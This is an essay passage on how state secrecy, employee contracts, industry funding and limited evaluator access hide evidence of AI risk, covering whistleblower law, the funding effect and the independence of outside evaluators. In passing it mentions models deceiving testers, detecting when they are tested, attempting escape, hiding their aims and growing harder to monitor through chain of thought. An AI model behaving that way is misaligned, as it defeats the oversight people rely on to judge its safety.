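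The American and Chinese governments both take some dangers seriously, especially those that threaten the state, and both resist slowing their own developers. Their private beliefs are harder to compare. American journalists, courts and opposition politicians sometimes obtain internal documents. China has no free press or legislative opposition to do the same, so outsiders can rarely check whether its officials' public statements match what they say in private.

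### Fallout and the Nevada sheep

The US government disputed evidence of danger on security grounds long before AI. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress created in 1946, both tested nuclear weapons and judged whether the tests were harming anyone. In the spring of 1953, it carried out eleven nuclear explosions in Nevada. About 4,400 of the roughly 11,700 sheep that grazed downwind died that season, many of them newborn lambs.

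Some of the veterinarians who examined the animals suspected radiation. In January 1954 the AEC announced that fallout had not killed them, and its investigators favoured explanations such as malnutrition. The ranchers sued. Judge Sherman Christensen ruled for the government in 1956, but in 1982, after more documents had come to light, he concluded that officials had deceived his court and ordered a new trial. An appeals court overruled him, finding that the ranchers had not proved fraud.

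The AEC had a scientific basis for its explanation, since its measurements suggested that the sheep had received too little external radiation to kill them. But the sheep had also eaten contaminated plants, and Harold Knapp, a scientist who had worked for the AEC, later calculated that this had exposed their guts to far larger doses. The original investigators may have been honestly mistaken, but they worked for an agency that had strong reasons to accept a reassuring answer.

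The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device in August 1953, and American weapons designers could work faster in Nevada than at the Pacific test sites. At a meeting in February 1955, Atomic Energy Commission member Thomas Murray said, "We must not let anything interfere with this series of tests—nothing." His remark is evidence of the pressure on the agency to keep testing, but not of a plan to lie about the deaths of ranchers' sheep. Compensating the ranchers would have cost little, but admitting that fallout had killed the animals would have led people living nearby to ask what it was doing to them.

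The AEC could have accepted that fallout was harmful and argued that keeping up with the Soviet Union justified the harm. Because it publicly played down the harm, people downwind could not judge whether it was justified or take simple precautions, such as giving children less fresh milk. In 1990 Congress apologised to them and offered payments to those who had developed certain cancers.

### How classification hides evidence from scientists

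Scientists check a claim by examining the data, repeating the measurements and looking for anything the first team missed. An outsider might notice, for example, that a study had ignored the fallout sheep swallowed. When a government classifies data, only people with a security clearance and an official need can see it. Those people often work for the agency whose conclusion they would be questioning, and they can't publish their objections.

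Officials also decide what to declassify. If they release a reassuring study and keep the worrying ones secret, readers don't know how many studies are missing, like the policymaker in the selective-sharing model.

Publishing a working jailbreak or instructions for making a weapon would help attackers, so there are good reasons to keep some AI results secret. But officials could often publish how many attempts succeeded, how much harm the results could do and who checked them, without revealing the method. They gave no such account when they restricted Anthropic's models in June, so outsiders could not tell whether the government had overreacted or the company was playing down a serious fault.

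Officials also kept the rules for later reviews confidential. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they shared draft standards for testing frontier models with the developers in July but had published none by the end of that month. On 9 September, a group of policy advocates asked Trump to release the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without seeing which tests the government requires, researchers can't say whether a model that passes them is safe.

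Secrecy also makes claims about the rival hard for the public to check. During the 1960 election campaign, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By the following year, secret satellite photographs showed that the United States was ahead. An official who says that classified intelligence shows China is about to overtake the United States similarly raises the threshold for acting on safety tests with a claim the public cannot check. Legislators can sometimes make the relevant records public. The figures on chips approved for China became public in November 2026 because Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licensing records.

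## What employees may say and what stays inside the company

When a company keeps a worrying test result to itself, outsiders usually learn about it only if an employee tells them. Employees run the tests, read the logs when a model misbehaves and hear managers discuss whether to release it anyway. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points out that often only the people who helped create a model know enough to identify its risks. Those people work under contracts that limit what they can say, and many own shares in the company.

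### Contracts, shares and careers

Confidentiality terms restrict which facts employees may disclose. An employee who knows that a model deceived its testers in 40 of 200 trials is not allowed to publish that figure, but she can usually still say that the company's models frighten her.

Non-disparagement clauses restrict opinions. Someone who has signed one may not criticise the company, even if she relies only on public facts.

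Shares give employees a financial reason to stay quiet. Employees normally earn their shares in stages, called vesting, and lose the unvested ones if they leave, which discourages them from resigning in protest. If the company can also cancel vested shares, former employees have a reason to stay quiet long after leaving. Even an employee whose shares cannot be cancelled will lose money if her disclosure lowers their price.

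Fear for their careers discourages employees from sharing facts or opinions, even when no contract forbids it. A manager can pass over a critic for promotion, and a rival company may not want to hire her. Beri and Baker (2026) note in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* that the AI industry is relatively tight-knit, so a critic may also lose friends.

An employee's published test result is much more useful to outsiders than her opinion, because other researchers can ask how the test worked and try to repeat it. If she says only that she is frightened, they have to decide how far to trust her.

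### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024 OpenAI routinely asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. According to Senator Warren's office (2024), those who broke the promise would lose all their vested equity in the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

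The news site Vox reported on the agreements in mid-May. OpenAI apologised, and on 23 May it sent a memo releasing former employees from the agreements. Until then, an outsider could have mistaken former employees' silence for a lack of complaints.

On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously. They wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", except to the companies that might be failing to address them, according to The Hill. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

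1. Make no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, and do not punish such criticism by taking away vested equity.
2. Give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, in which employees may raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

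OpenAI had already met much of the first demand by dropping its non-disparagement clauses. The fourth demand went far further, because it would let employees publish confidential facts, but only as a last resort.

In July news broke that OpenAI whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes an accompanying letter to the SEC's chair, dated 1 July. According to Senator Warren's office, the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements:

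- made no exception to the non-disparagement clauses for reports to the SEC;
- required the company's consent before an employee gave confidential information to federal authorities;
- required employees to keep the agreements themselves secret;
- made employees give up the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

The whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts, not the safety of its models. They had a legal basis for challenging the contracts because securities rules forbid companies from stopping people from reporting possible violations to the SEC, but they had no comparable law to use against a dangerous model.

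OpenAI told a group of senators on 31 July that it had cancelled the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees. It said its handbook now made clear that staff could report to any government agency. It also pointed to an anonymous "Integrity Line" it had set up in March. Warren's office asked how many reports the line had received and how many had reached the board. Those numbers matter because a company can handle concerns raised through its own hotline without anyone outside learning of them. None of these changes gave employees a right to publish internal test results.

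### Dangers that break no law

Most American whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are legal. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company that finds in testing that its new model, after a little jailbreaking, can plan cyberattacks that could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company adds safeguards that its employees think anyone could get around, misrepresents the test results in public and releases the model to keep up with its rivals. It may not have broken any law, so if an employee reports the results in confidence to a government agency and the company fires her, she may have no legal remedy.

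California tried to close part of this gap with SB 53, a 2025 law that also requires large developers to publish their safety plans. It protects some employees who report a danger even if nobody has broken a law, and it overrides contracts that would stop them. But Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The final text covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who comes across an alarming result does not qualify.

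Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The table compares its main terms with California's.

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Pending in Congress |
| Who is protected | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and contractors |
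| Dangers covered | A risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security |
| Lawbreaking covered | Violations of SB 53 | Violations of federal law involving AI |
| Who may receive the report | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain people inside the company | Government officials, people inside the company |
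| Reports to journalists | Not protected | Not protected |

In Bullock and Arnold's example, the expected damage is far below $1 billion. Unless the attacks could also kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, SB 53 probably would not protect an employee who reported the danger. The federal bill probably would, if the employee reported it to the government. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law already uses the "substantial and specific" standard for government employees, and that courts have not required a catastrophe to meet it.

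The word "specific" still limits what the bill would protect. Bullock and Arnold expect that it would not cover reports of highly speculative future harms. Many warnings about catastrophic misalignment are based on a trend, and the employee may not be able to name a specific danger from any existing system. For example, she may fear that next year's model will escape human control because this year's has become better at hiding its aims.

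The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. In June he and Chris Coons, a Democrat, had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Lau and colleagues report that on 1 December members were still trying to add other AI measures to that bill.

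A House draft, the Great American AI Act, offered a third route through its own whistleblower terms. Its authors split it into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One author hoped to recombine the bills for a vote in December. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

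### What a company may fairly keep secret

Companies need some secrecy. A rival that obtained the details of a training method could copy years of work. Bullock and Arnold warn that an overly broad law might let disgruntled employees hand over technical secrets without punishment. Foreign governments also have reason to recruit employees as spies. In September two senators proposed making the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they vet staff and prevent theft of their models, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

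Confidentiality can also protect the quality of the evidence. An employee might leak an alarming result that turns out to come from a faulty test. Engineers may stop writing frank criticism if they expect every message to appear in the press, which would leave the company with a worse record of its own problems.

These are better reasons for keeping material from the public than for keeping it from a government official who is bound to protect it. Both SB 53 and the federal bill protect confidential reports to the authorities but not leaks to journalists. But other scientists cannot check evidence reported in confidence, just as they cannot check classified data. The public also has to rely on the official to act, and an official who puts the race with China first may do nothing.

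### What happened to earlier whistleblowers

To study why whistleblowers speak out and what happens to them afterwards, Beri and Baker randomly selected 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields, such as the person's motives and the employer's response. Where the sources left some cases unclear, they give a range. The low end counts every unclear case as a "no" and the high end counts it as a "yes".

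| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Had at least partly moral motives | At least 87% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their careers | 43–57% |
| Hesitated for fear of retaliation | 43–83% |
| Hesitated because they doubted anyone would act | 40–83% |
| Had financial motives | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% ended up going outside it. At least four received death threats.

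All 30 people got a report out, and most became well known. The sample excludes people who stayed silent, so the study cannot measure how many people stay silent out of fear. Retaliation may also help make a case famous, so the 57–67% figure may be too high for ordinary whistleblowers. As Beri and Baker acknowledge, anonymity is probably rarer in this sample than elsewhere, because journalists find it easier to tell a story about a named person.

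The cases also moved slowly by the standards of AI development. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. But in the 19 cases where the wrongdoing was ongoing and its end date is known, it typically lasted about three years, long enough for a frontier developer to release many models.

Beri and Baker recommend paying whistleblowers a share of any fine that results from their report. The SEC pays 10–30%, and they suggest that AI employees may need more because they have more to lose. To match the nearly $2 million that Kokotajlo risked, a 10% reward would require a fine of almost $20 million. But companies are fined only for breaking the law, so an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law would get no reward. The federal bill offers no rewards.

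### Evidence that no employee has

Protecting employees helps only if the company has gathered evidence for them to reveal. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, look at tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals, and distinguish four practices that can prevent people from learning about risks:

- **Information generation:** influencing what research people do and how they do it. A developer that never tests a model for deception has no result to leak.
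- **Information visibility:** controlling who sees the results, inside the company as well as outside. Confidentiality terms do this.
- **Perceived credibility:** shaping how people interpret evidence and how far they trust it, for instance by calling every bad test artificial.
- **Information acknowledgement:** avoiding or limiting recognition of a risk. A manager might call an escape attempt a "software bug" and close the file.

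The list identifies practices to look for but doesn't show how often AI developers use them. Whistleblower protection mainly helps make existing information visible outside the company. Ezell and Bucknall also propose making experiments mandatory and moving risk assessment outside the company, either of which could produce evidence that no employee currently has.

### Employees who spoke openly in 2026

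Some AI employees now speak more frankly than would be likely if their employers were silencing them. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Leaving cost him money, because he resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He still had a financial interest, however, because he owned shares in OpenAI.

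Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He made this criticism of the state of the work he led while still employed there.

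In July more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing it. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026).

The letter is good evidence that concern is widespread inside these companies, but weaker evidence that employees can safely contradict their employers. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both made supportive public statements. An Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with the chief executive. The request was also mild. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz notes that the statement asked for preparation rather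 than an immediate slowdown and did not spell out the full existential threat, which allowed people with different views to sign.

Even so, many signers withheld their names. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on the day the statement appeared, when 267 of its 1,134 signatures, or nearly a quarter, were anonymous. Some of these signers may have feared their employers, and others may have wanted to avoid publicity.

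A dispute at OpenAI suggests why employees might still be cautious about speaking up. In January 2026 the company fired a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

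OpenAI later fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, two of whom had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, they said that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They denied leaking information to a news site.

The letter gives only the researchers' side, and neither case proves retaliation. But even without proof, employees who cannot tell what conduct led to a dismissal may avoid anything that might have been the reason, including conversations with outside safety experts.

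### Do specific findings get out?

Coxon's and Hubinger's best-known statements were opinions and forecasts. Coxon did describe one fact about the models, that they can detect when people are testing them, and Anthropic disclosed much the same thing to investors the following month. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, and that he was worried about the future.

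That remark counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour, because Coxon would have been less likely to make it if he had known of a buried test result. But he had worked there for only four months, on the initial training of models, and might not have seen such a result. His silence about specific tests is harder to interpret, because he could have written much the same post whether he had no damaging findings to report or was keeping them confidential.

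According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible, but that he hears "the same people express fear privately". If he is right, their public statements understate their worry, but outsiders cannot check his claim because he was reporting private conversations.

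Specific facts do sometimes become public. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft at first denied this, then admitted it after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and journalists pursued the story. The test became public in 2024, more than a year after OpenAI began selling GPT-4. Senator Warren's office cites the case.

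The Hugging Face attack became public much sooner, but it had a victim outside OpenAI, so the company could not have kept it entirely secret. A failed internal test has no outside victim, so unless the developer publishes it in an incident report or employees leak it, nobody outside the company knows to ask about it.

Employees can also reveal that a problem exists without revealing how serious it is. Korbak and colleagues mention that one of them had investigated why OpenAI's newest models had become harder to monitor through their "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. An outsider would need the measurements to know how much harder it had become for engineers to detect misbehaviour.

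A company can also tolerate general warnings about AI more easily than a bad test result for a particular model, as Anthropic's share sale suggested. The number of employees who say AI is dangerous is therefore weak evidence of how many test results they are keeping private.

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, have signalled that they will investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A committee with subpoena power could demand a developer's internal test results and compare them with the ones it published. Lawyers made the same comparison for cigarette companies about forty years after the companies first promised to tell the public the truth.

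## Industry money and computing power in AI safety research

Outside researchers, such as those at universities, can test commercial AI models and publish evidence of danger without leaking it or breaking an employment contract. But many of them take money from AI companies, run experiments on the companies' computers or need the companies' permission to examine a model closely. That dependence could affect their findings even if all of them are honest.

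### The funding effect in medicine

The funding effect is the tendency of sponsored research to reach conclusions that favour the sponsor. To measure it, researchers collect many studies of similar questions, sort them by funder, and compare how often each group reaches a favourable conclusion. Medicine suits this method because clinical trials in the same area are often similar enough to combine and, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* points out, most trial reports name their funders.

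One of the largest recorded effects of industry ties on research conclusions concerns second-hand smoke. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews of the research. Thirty-nine, or 37%, concluded that second-hand smoke was not harmful. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 31 of the 106 reviews, and 29 of those 31 reached that conclusion, compared with 10 of the other 75.

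After Barnes and Bero adjusted for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, the odds of finding no harm were still 88 times higher for authors with industry ties. Odds make the gap sound bigger than percentages do, because they compare the number of reviews that found no harm with the number that didn't. That was 29 to 2 for industry-linked reviews and 10 to 65 for the others. In percentages, 94% of the industry-linked reviews found no harm, compared with 13% of the others, a roughly sevenfold difference.

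The effect is smaller for drugs and medical devices. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers comparing sponsored studies with others. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 out of 100 independent studies found that the product worked, about 76 out of 100 sponsored ones would. For harmful side effects, Cochrane had only four papers to combine and could not tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

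The sponsored studies did no worse on most standard checks of method, and they did better on blinding, which keeps patients or doctors from knowing who gets the treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often, so a peer reviewer who checked only the methods would have missed the problem.

The effect also varies by field. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reports that five of 11 studies of surgical research found it. In nutrition, *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) recounts, the odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion were about seven times higher when industry paid for the whole study. Some of the difference may not come from bias, because a company that tests only its most promising drugs will get good results more often. Cochrane nevertheless attributes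 the pattern to industry bias.

The tobacco reviews probably show a larger effect partly because reviewing research leaves more room for judgement than counting deaths in a trial. AI safety research also leaves a lot to judgement, such as whether a test scenario was realistic enough to matter, so it could be more vulnerable to industry influence than drug research.

### How far AI research depends on companies

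AI companies employ many of the researchers and own most of the computers needed to train large models. In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. University researchers who want to study such models usually have to use ones that companies have trained.

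Companies also pay academics directly. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They looked for funding from, or work at, any of 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Forty-nine of the professors had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

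Of those 49, 32 had received money from one of the companies at some point, including as students or interns. One had not, and the records of the other 16 were too incomplete to tell. The most quoted result, 97%, is 32 out of 33, which leaves out the unknown cases. The true share could be anywhere from 65% to 98%. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) gives the 97% without mentioning that the unknown cases were left out. Casper and colleagues similarly say that the large majority of computer science professors have had such ties, although Abdalla and Abdalla could establish them for only 125 of the 267.

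Direct research funding was less common than ties of any kind. Among professors whose funding was known, 58% of those who had written about ethics had received a grant or award from one of the companies. The share was the same among all professors working on AI, so the companies do not seem to have singled out the ethicists.

Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that the companies set out to influence anyone, because no lawsuit has exposed internal documents like those of the tobacco companies. Their sample covers professors at four elite universities before ChatGPT existed, few of whom were studying catastrophic risk. They also recorded only which professors took industry money and did not measure what those professors concluded.

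### Measuring topics instead of conclusions

Studies from 2025 and 2026 come closer to measuring a funding effect, but they do not compare conclusions. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature* and related journals. It found that 49% had at least one author who had recently worked for, taken money from or collaborated with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Only 20% of the 295 papers disclosed such a tie. Among the 227 that declared no competing interests, 42% had one of these ties.

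This definition is broad because a study of the platform X counts as having industry ties even if the only tie is a paper that one author wrote with a Microsoft employee. Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms themselves behave. This pattern would benefit a company that wanted to blame its users, but it would also occur if researchers who study users had more reason to work with companies. Bak-Coleman and West's team say they cannot prove that money redirected the research.

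For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used an OpenAI model to help sort the papers by topic. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance, where models already in use could do serious harm.

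The figure for the universities was 6%, so company money can't be the whole explanation. Academics may avoid these subjects because they lack the data, which companies collect from their customers and rarely share.

AI companies publish a great deal about misalignment, one possible source of catastrophic risk, whereas the cigarette companies' research committee mostly avoided studying the effects of smoking. AI companies have a commercial reason to study misalignment, because customers want models that follow instructions. But a researcher can spend years making models more obedient without asking whether the current one is safe enough to release.

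Company research also gets more attention. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of papers with industry funding has fallen slightly since 2020, while other researchers have cited such papers more. These citations measure the companies' influence but don't show that their research is biased.

A direct test for a funding effect in AI research would need many studies of the same question by teams with different funders. For example, several teams could run the same agreed test on one model and each write its own conclusions. Other scientists who did not know who had funded each team could then read only the results and judge how dangerous the model looked. If company-funded teams consistently described the model as less dangerous than these scientists did, and independent teams did not, that would be good evidence that funding affected the conclusions.

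### How dependence could bias honest researchers

A sponsor can influence a field by choosing which questions to pay for. Coca-Cola funded a lot of research linking obesity to lack of exercise. Lack of exercise may well contribute to obesity, but a reader who saw mostly that research would underestimate sugar's role. An AI developer that funded only work on preventing criminal misuse could similarly draw attention away from what its models might do on their own. No scientist would have to change a result. Those already interested in misuse would publish more because they had funding, an effect called industrial selection.

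Researchers also depend on companies for access. A researcher who uses a model as an ordinary customer can see its answers, but not its training data, internal workings or logs of other people's use. Testing with this limited access can show that a model misbehaves, but it is poorly suited to explaining why or measuring how often it happens in real use.

Even when a company shares its data with researchers, the data can be incomplete, as happened in earlier work with Meta. In their 2025 paper on technology research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a programme in which academics waited nearly two years for data from Facebook. The academics had produced several papers before they learned that the data omitted nearly half of the users whose political preferences were known. Nobody has shown that the omission was deliberate, but the academics had no second source to check the data against.

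In a later project on the 2020 US election, Meta had to approve every experiment. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content during the study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting filters on a factory only while someone is measuring its pollution. The academics could have reported their measurements accurately and still given a misleading picture of how the platform normally works.

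A company that can approve research before publication has another chance to influence the result. The tobacco company Philip Morris paid for a review of smoking and sudden infant death, and its executives commented on the draft. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* reports that the draft treated smoke in the home after birth as an independent risk, but the version published after those comments described its role as less well established.

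AI companies have reviewed their own scientists' papers in a similar way. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, leaked documents revealed that Google had told researchers to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its policy and public relations staff before writing about some subjects. Those instructions applied to employees but also affect academics who write papers with them. A scientist who expects a long argument over one alarming sentence may leave that sentence out of the first draft.

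Career prospects influence researchers more slowly. An academic who hopes for a job at a frontier developer, or for her students to get one, has a reason not to annoy that company. Companies also help decide who becomes prominent. In the 2026 social media study, one tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of industry support, and those who had published six or more papers in the leading journals almost always had industry ties. About a third of the academic editors also had ties. Editors decide which papers get published, and they may sincerely prefer the kind of research that made their own careers.

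### Outside evaluators who need the developer's permission

These pressures are strongest for organisations that test new models before release, because only the developer can give them access. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, has avoided one conflict of interest by taking no payment from developers for its evaluations. However, some developers have given it free access and computing credits, and it still needs developers' permission to test unreleased models.

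When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. OpenAI had shared sensitive information, and METR said its other reports had not required such approval. The review may have removed only trade secrets. Readers can't check this, but they know from the disclosure that OpenAI could have asked for changes.

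Evaluators that need a developer's permission to test its models can still report unfavorable findings, as METR's blunt verdict on the Hugging Face attack showed. But that attack was already public. An evaluator that finds a fault nobody else knows about is in a weaker position, because the developer can refuse to let it test the next model and outsiders may never learn why.

Evaluators that charge developers have a further reason to please them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a market in which the evaluator is a company that charges for testing. Average safety in the simulated industry dropped slightly, but the effect was too small and uncertain to support a firm conclusion.

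A developer can also mislead people by choosing which of many honest tests to publicise. Before releasing Llama 4 in 2025, Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. If N versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will on average be roughly

average score + σ × √(2 ln N)

where σ is the typical size of the chance differences. For 27 versions, the formula gives 2.6σ above the average, though it overstates the effect for small numbers and the exact figure is about 2σ. If chance typically moves a score by 15 points, the best of the 27 will look about 30 points better than it is. A developer could do the same with safety tests by trying many versions and reporting the one that misbehaved least. An evaluator can prevent this by publishing every result, if its contract allows.

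In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. This could greatly improve evaluators' access, since they could read logs and watch a model during training. It could also make them less independent, because people who spend every day with a developer's engineers may adopt their assumptions, become their friends or want to join them.

The companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to outside assessment but named no common auditor, so a developer could pick one whose methods tend to find fewer faults. An evaluator would be more independent if the developer could not end the arrangement after a bad result, had no say over the conclusions, and could remove only specified secrets from a report, such as details of its training methods.

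### Funders who already expect catastrophe

Much of the safety research outside companies depends on donors who already think AI could cause a catastrophe. One of the largest has been Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Carlsmith's former employer. These donors naturally choose researchers who share their concern. A scientist who finds that a feared behaviour hardly ever occurs may struggle to justify another grant to study it, while a colleague with a frightening result gets invited to conferences.

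A bias toward finding danger is therefore plausible, and nobody seems to have measured it either. Unlike a tobacco company, a foundation has no sales to lose if AI turns out to be safe, and it can spend its money on something else. But its staff may have built their careers on the danger, and conviction can distort judgement even when no profit is at stake, as Oreskes and Conway argue it did for the physicists who disputed global warming.

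Foundations with other concerns have their own leanings. Strauss and colleagues, who recommend giving outsiders more access to companies' data, had support from the Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the McGovern Foundation. Their recommendation may still be right, but readers who discount company-funded research should be equally careful here. Google applied the same reasoning to its critics when it questioned the work of Campaign for Accountability on the grounds that Oracle, a competitor with a reason to hurt Google, had funded it.

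Companies with a reputation for safety have mixed incentives. An alarming laboratory result can help Anthropic recruit worried researchers and persuade customers that it is careful. Hiscott describes a more cynical theory that AI leaders exaggerate the danger so that regulators will rely on them for advice. But neither motive would lead a company to publicise a serious fault in a model it is already selling.

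Industry money and philanthropic money may also become harder to tell apart. Anthropic's founders have pledged stakes worth at least $112 billion in total to charity. If they give some of those shares to safety research, laboratories with no contract with Anthropic could depend on its share price.

The table sets out the error that each source of support makes more likely.

| Who provides the money or access | Finding it would welcome | Likely error |
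|---|---|---|
| Developer, for tests of its own model | The model is safe enough to sell | Missing or playing down faults in current products |
| Developer known for safety | AI is dangerous, but its methods work | Overstating future dangers and its own remedies |
| Competitor | The other company's model is unsafe | Overstating a rival's faults |
| Donor worried about catastrophe | The danger is serious and research can reduce it | Overstating catastrophic risk and neglecting everyday harms |
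| Government in a race | Its own country's systems are safe and foreign ones are not | Playing down dangers at home and overstating them abroad |

These predictions are about averages, so they can't show that a particular study is wrong, but they help a reader decide how much weight to give it. A developer's report of a serious fault in its own best-selling model is more convincing than its report that it found none. Similarly, a group that fears catastrophe is most convincing when it reports that it looked for a dangerous behaviour and didn't find it. Agreement between groups with opposite biases also makes a finding more credible, unless both relied on the same data from the developer.

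### What public money and computing would change

Public grants would let researchers choose questions that neither companies nor worried donors want to fund. Public computers would let them run large experiments without asking a company for computing credits. Researchers could download open-weight models, which developers release for anyone to run, then examine their internal workings and publish the results without anyone's permission.

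The effect on researchers' choices might be small. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) compares scientific papers by source of funding. Papers with public funding were slightly more likely to use open-weight models, and papers that relied on computing credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely to. But the second gap shrank to 1.1 points, too small to distinguish from chance, among papers with complete information about the authors' countries. The source of funding explained less than 1% of the variation between papers, less than the year or field did.

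Public computing also would not give researchers access to models that developers keep private, which include most of the strongest ones. A professor with a thousand chips still can't examine the inside of Claude if Anthropic refuses. Governments would have to require developers to grant access. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which lays the groundwork for researchers to obtain data from online platforms. Strauss and colleagues propose a similar system for AI, in which approved researchers could study records of how models behave in real use. They would protect companies from some legal liability for what the records reveal, since a company that fears lawsuits will share as little as it can.

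Governments, too, have a stake in the results of research they fund, as the Atomic Energy Commission's investigation of the Nevada sheep deaths showed. Public grants can also reinforce a bias that company money has created, as they did in Holman and Bruner's model.

Developers could pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators. A government could charge each developer a fee and have an independent body assign evaluators from a qualified list, changing the assignments every year or two. An evaluator could then report a serious fault without losing income. It would still need the model, so the law would also have to require the developer to hand it over.

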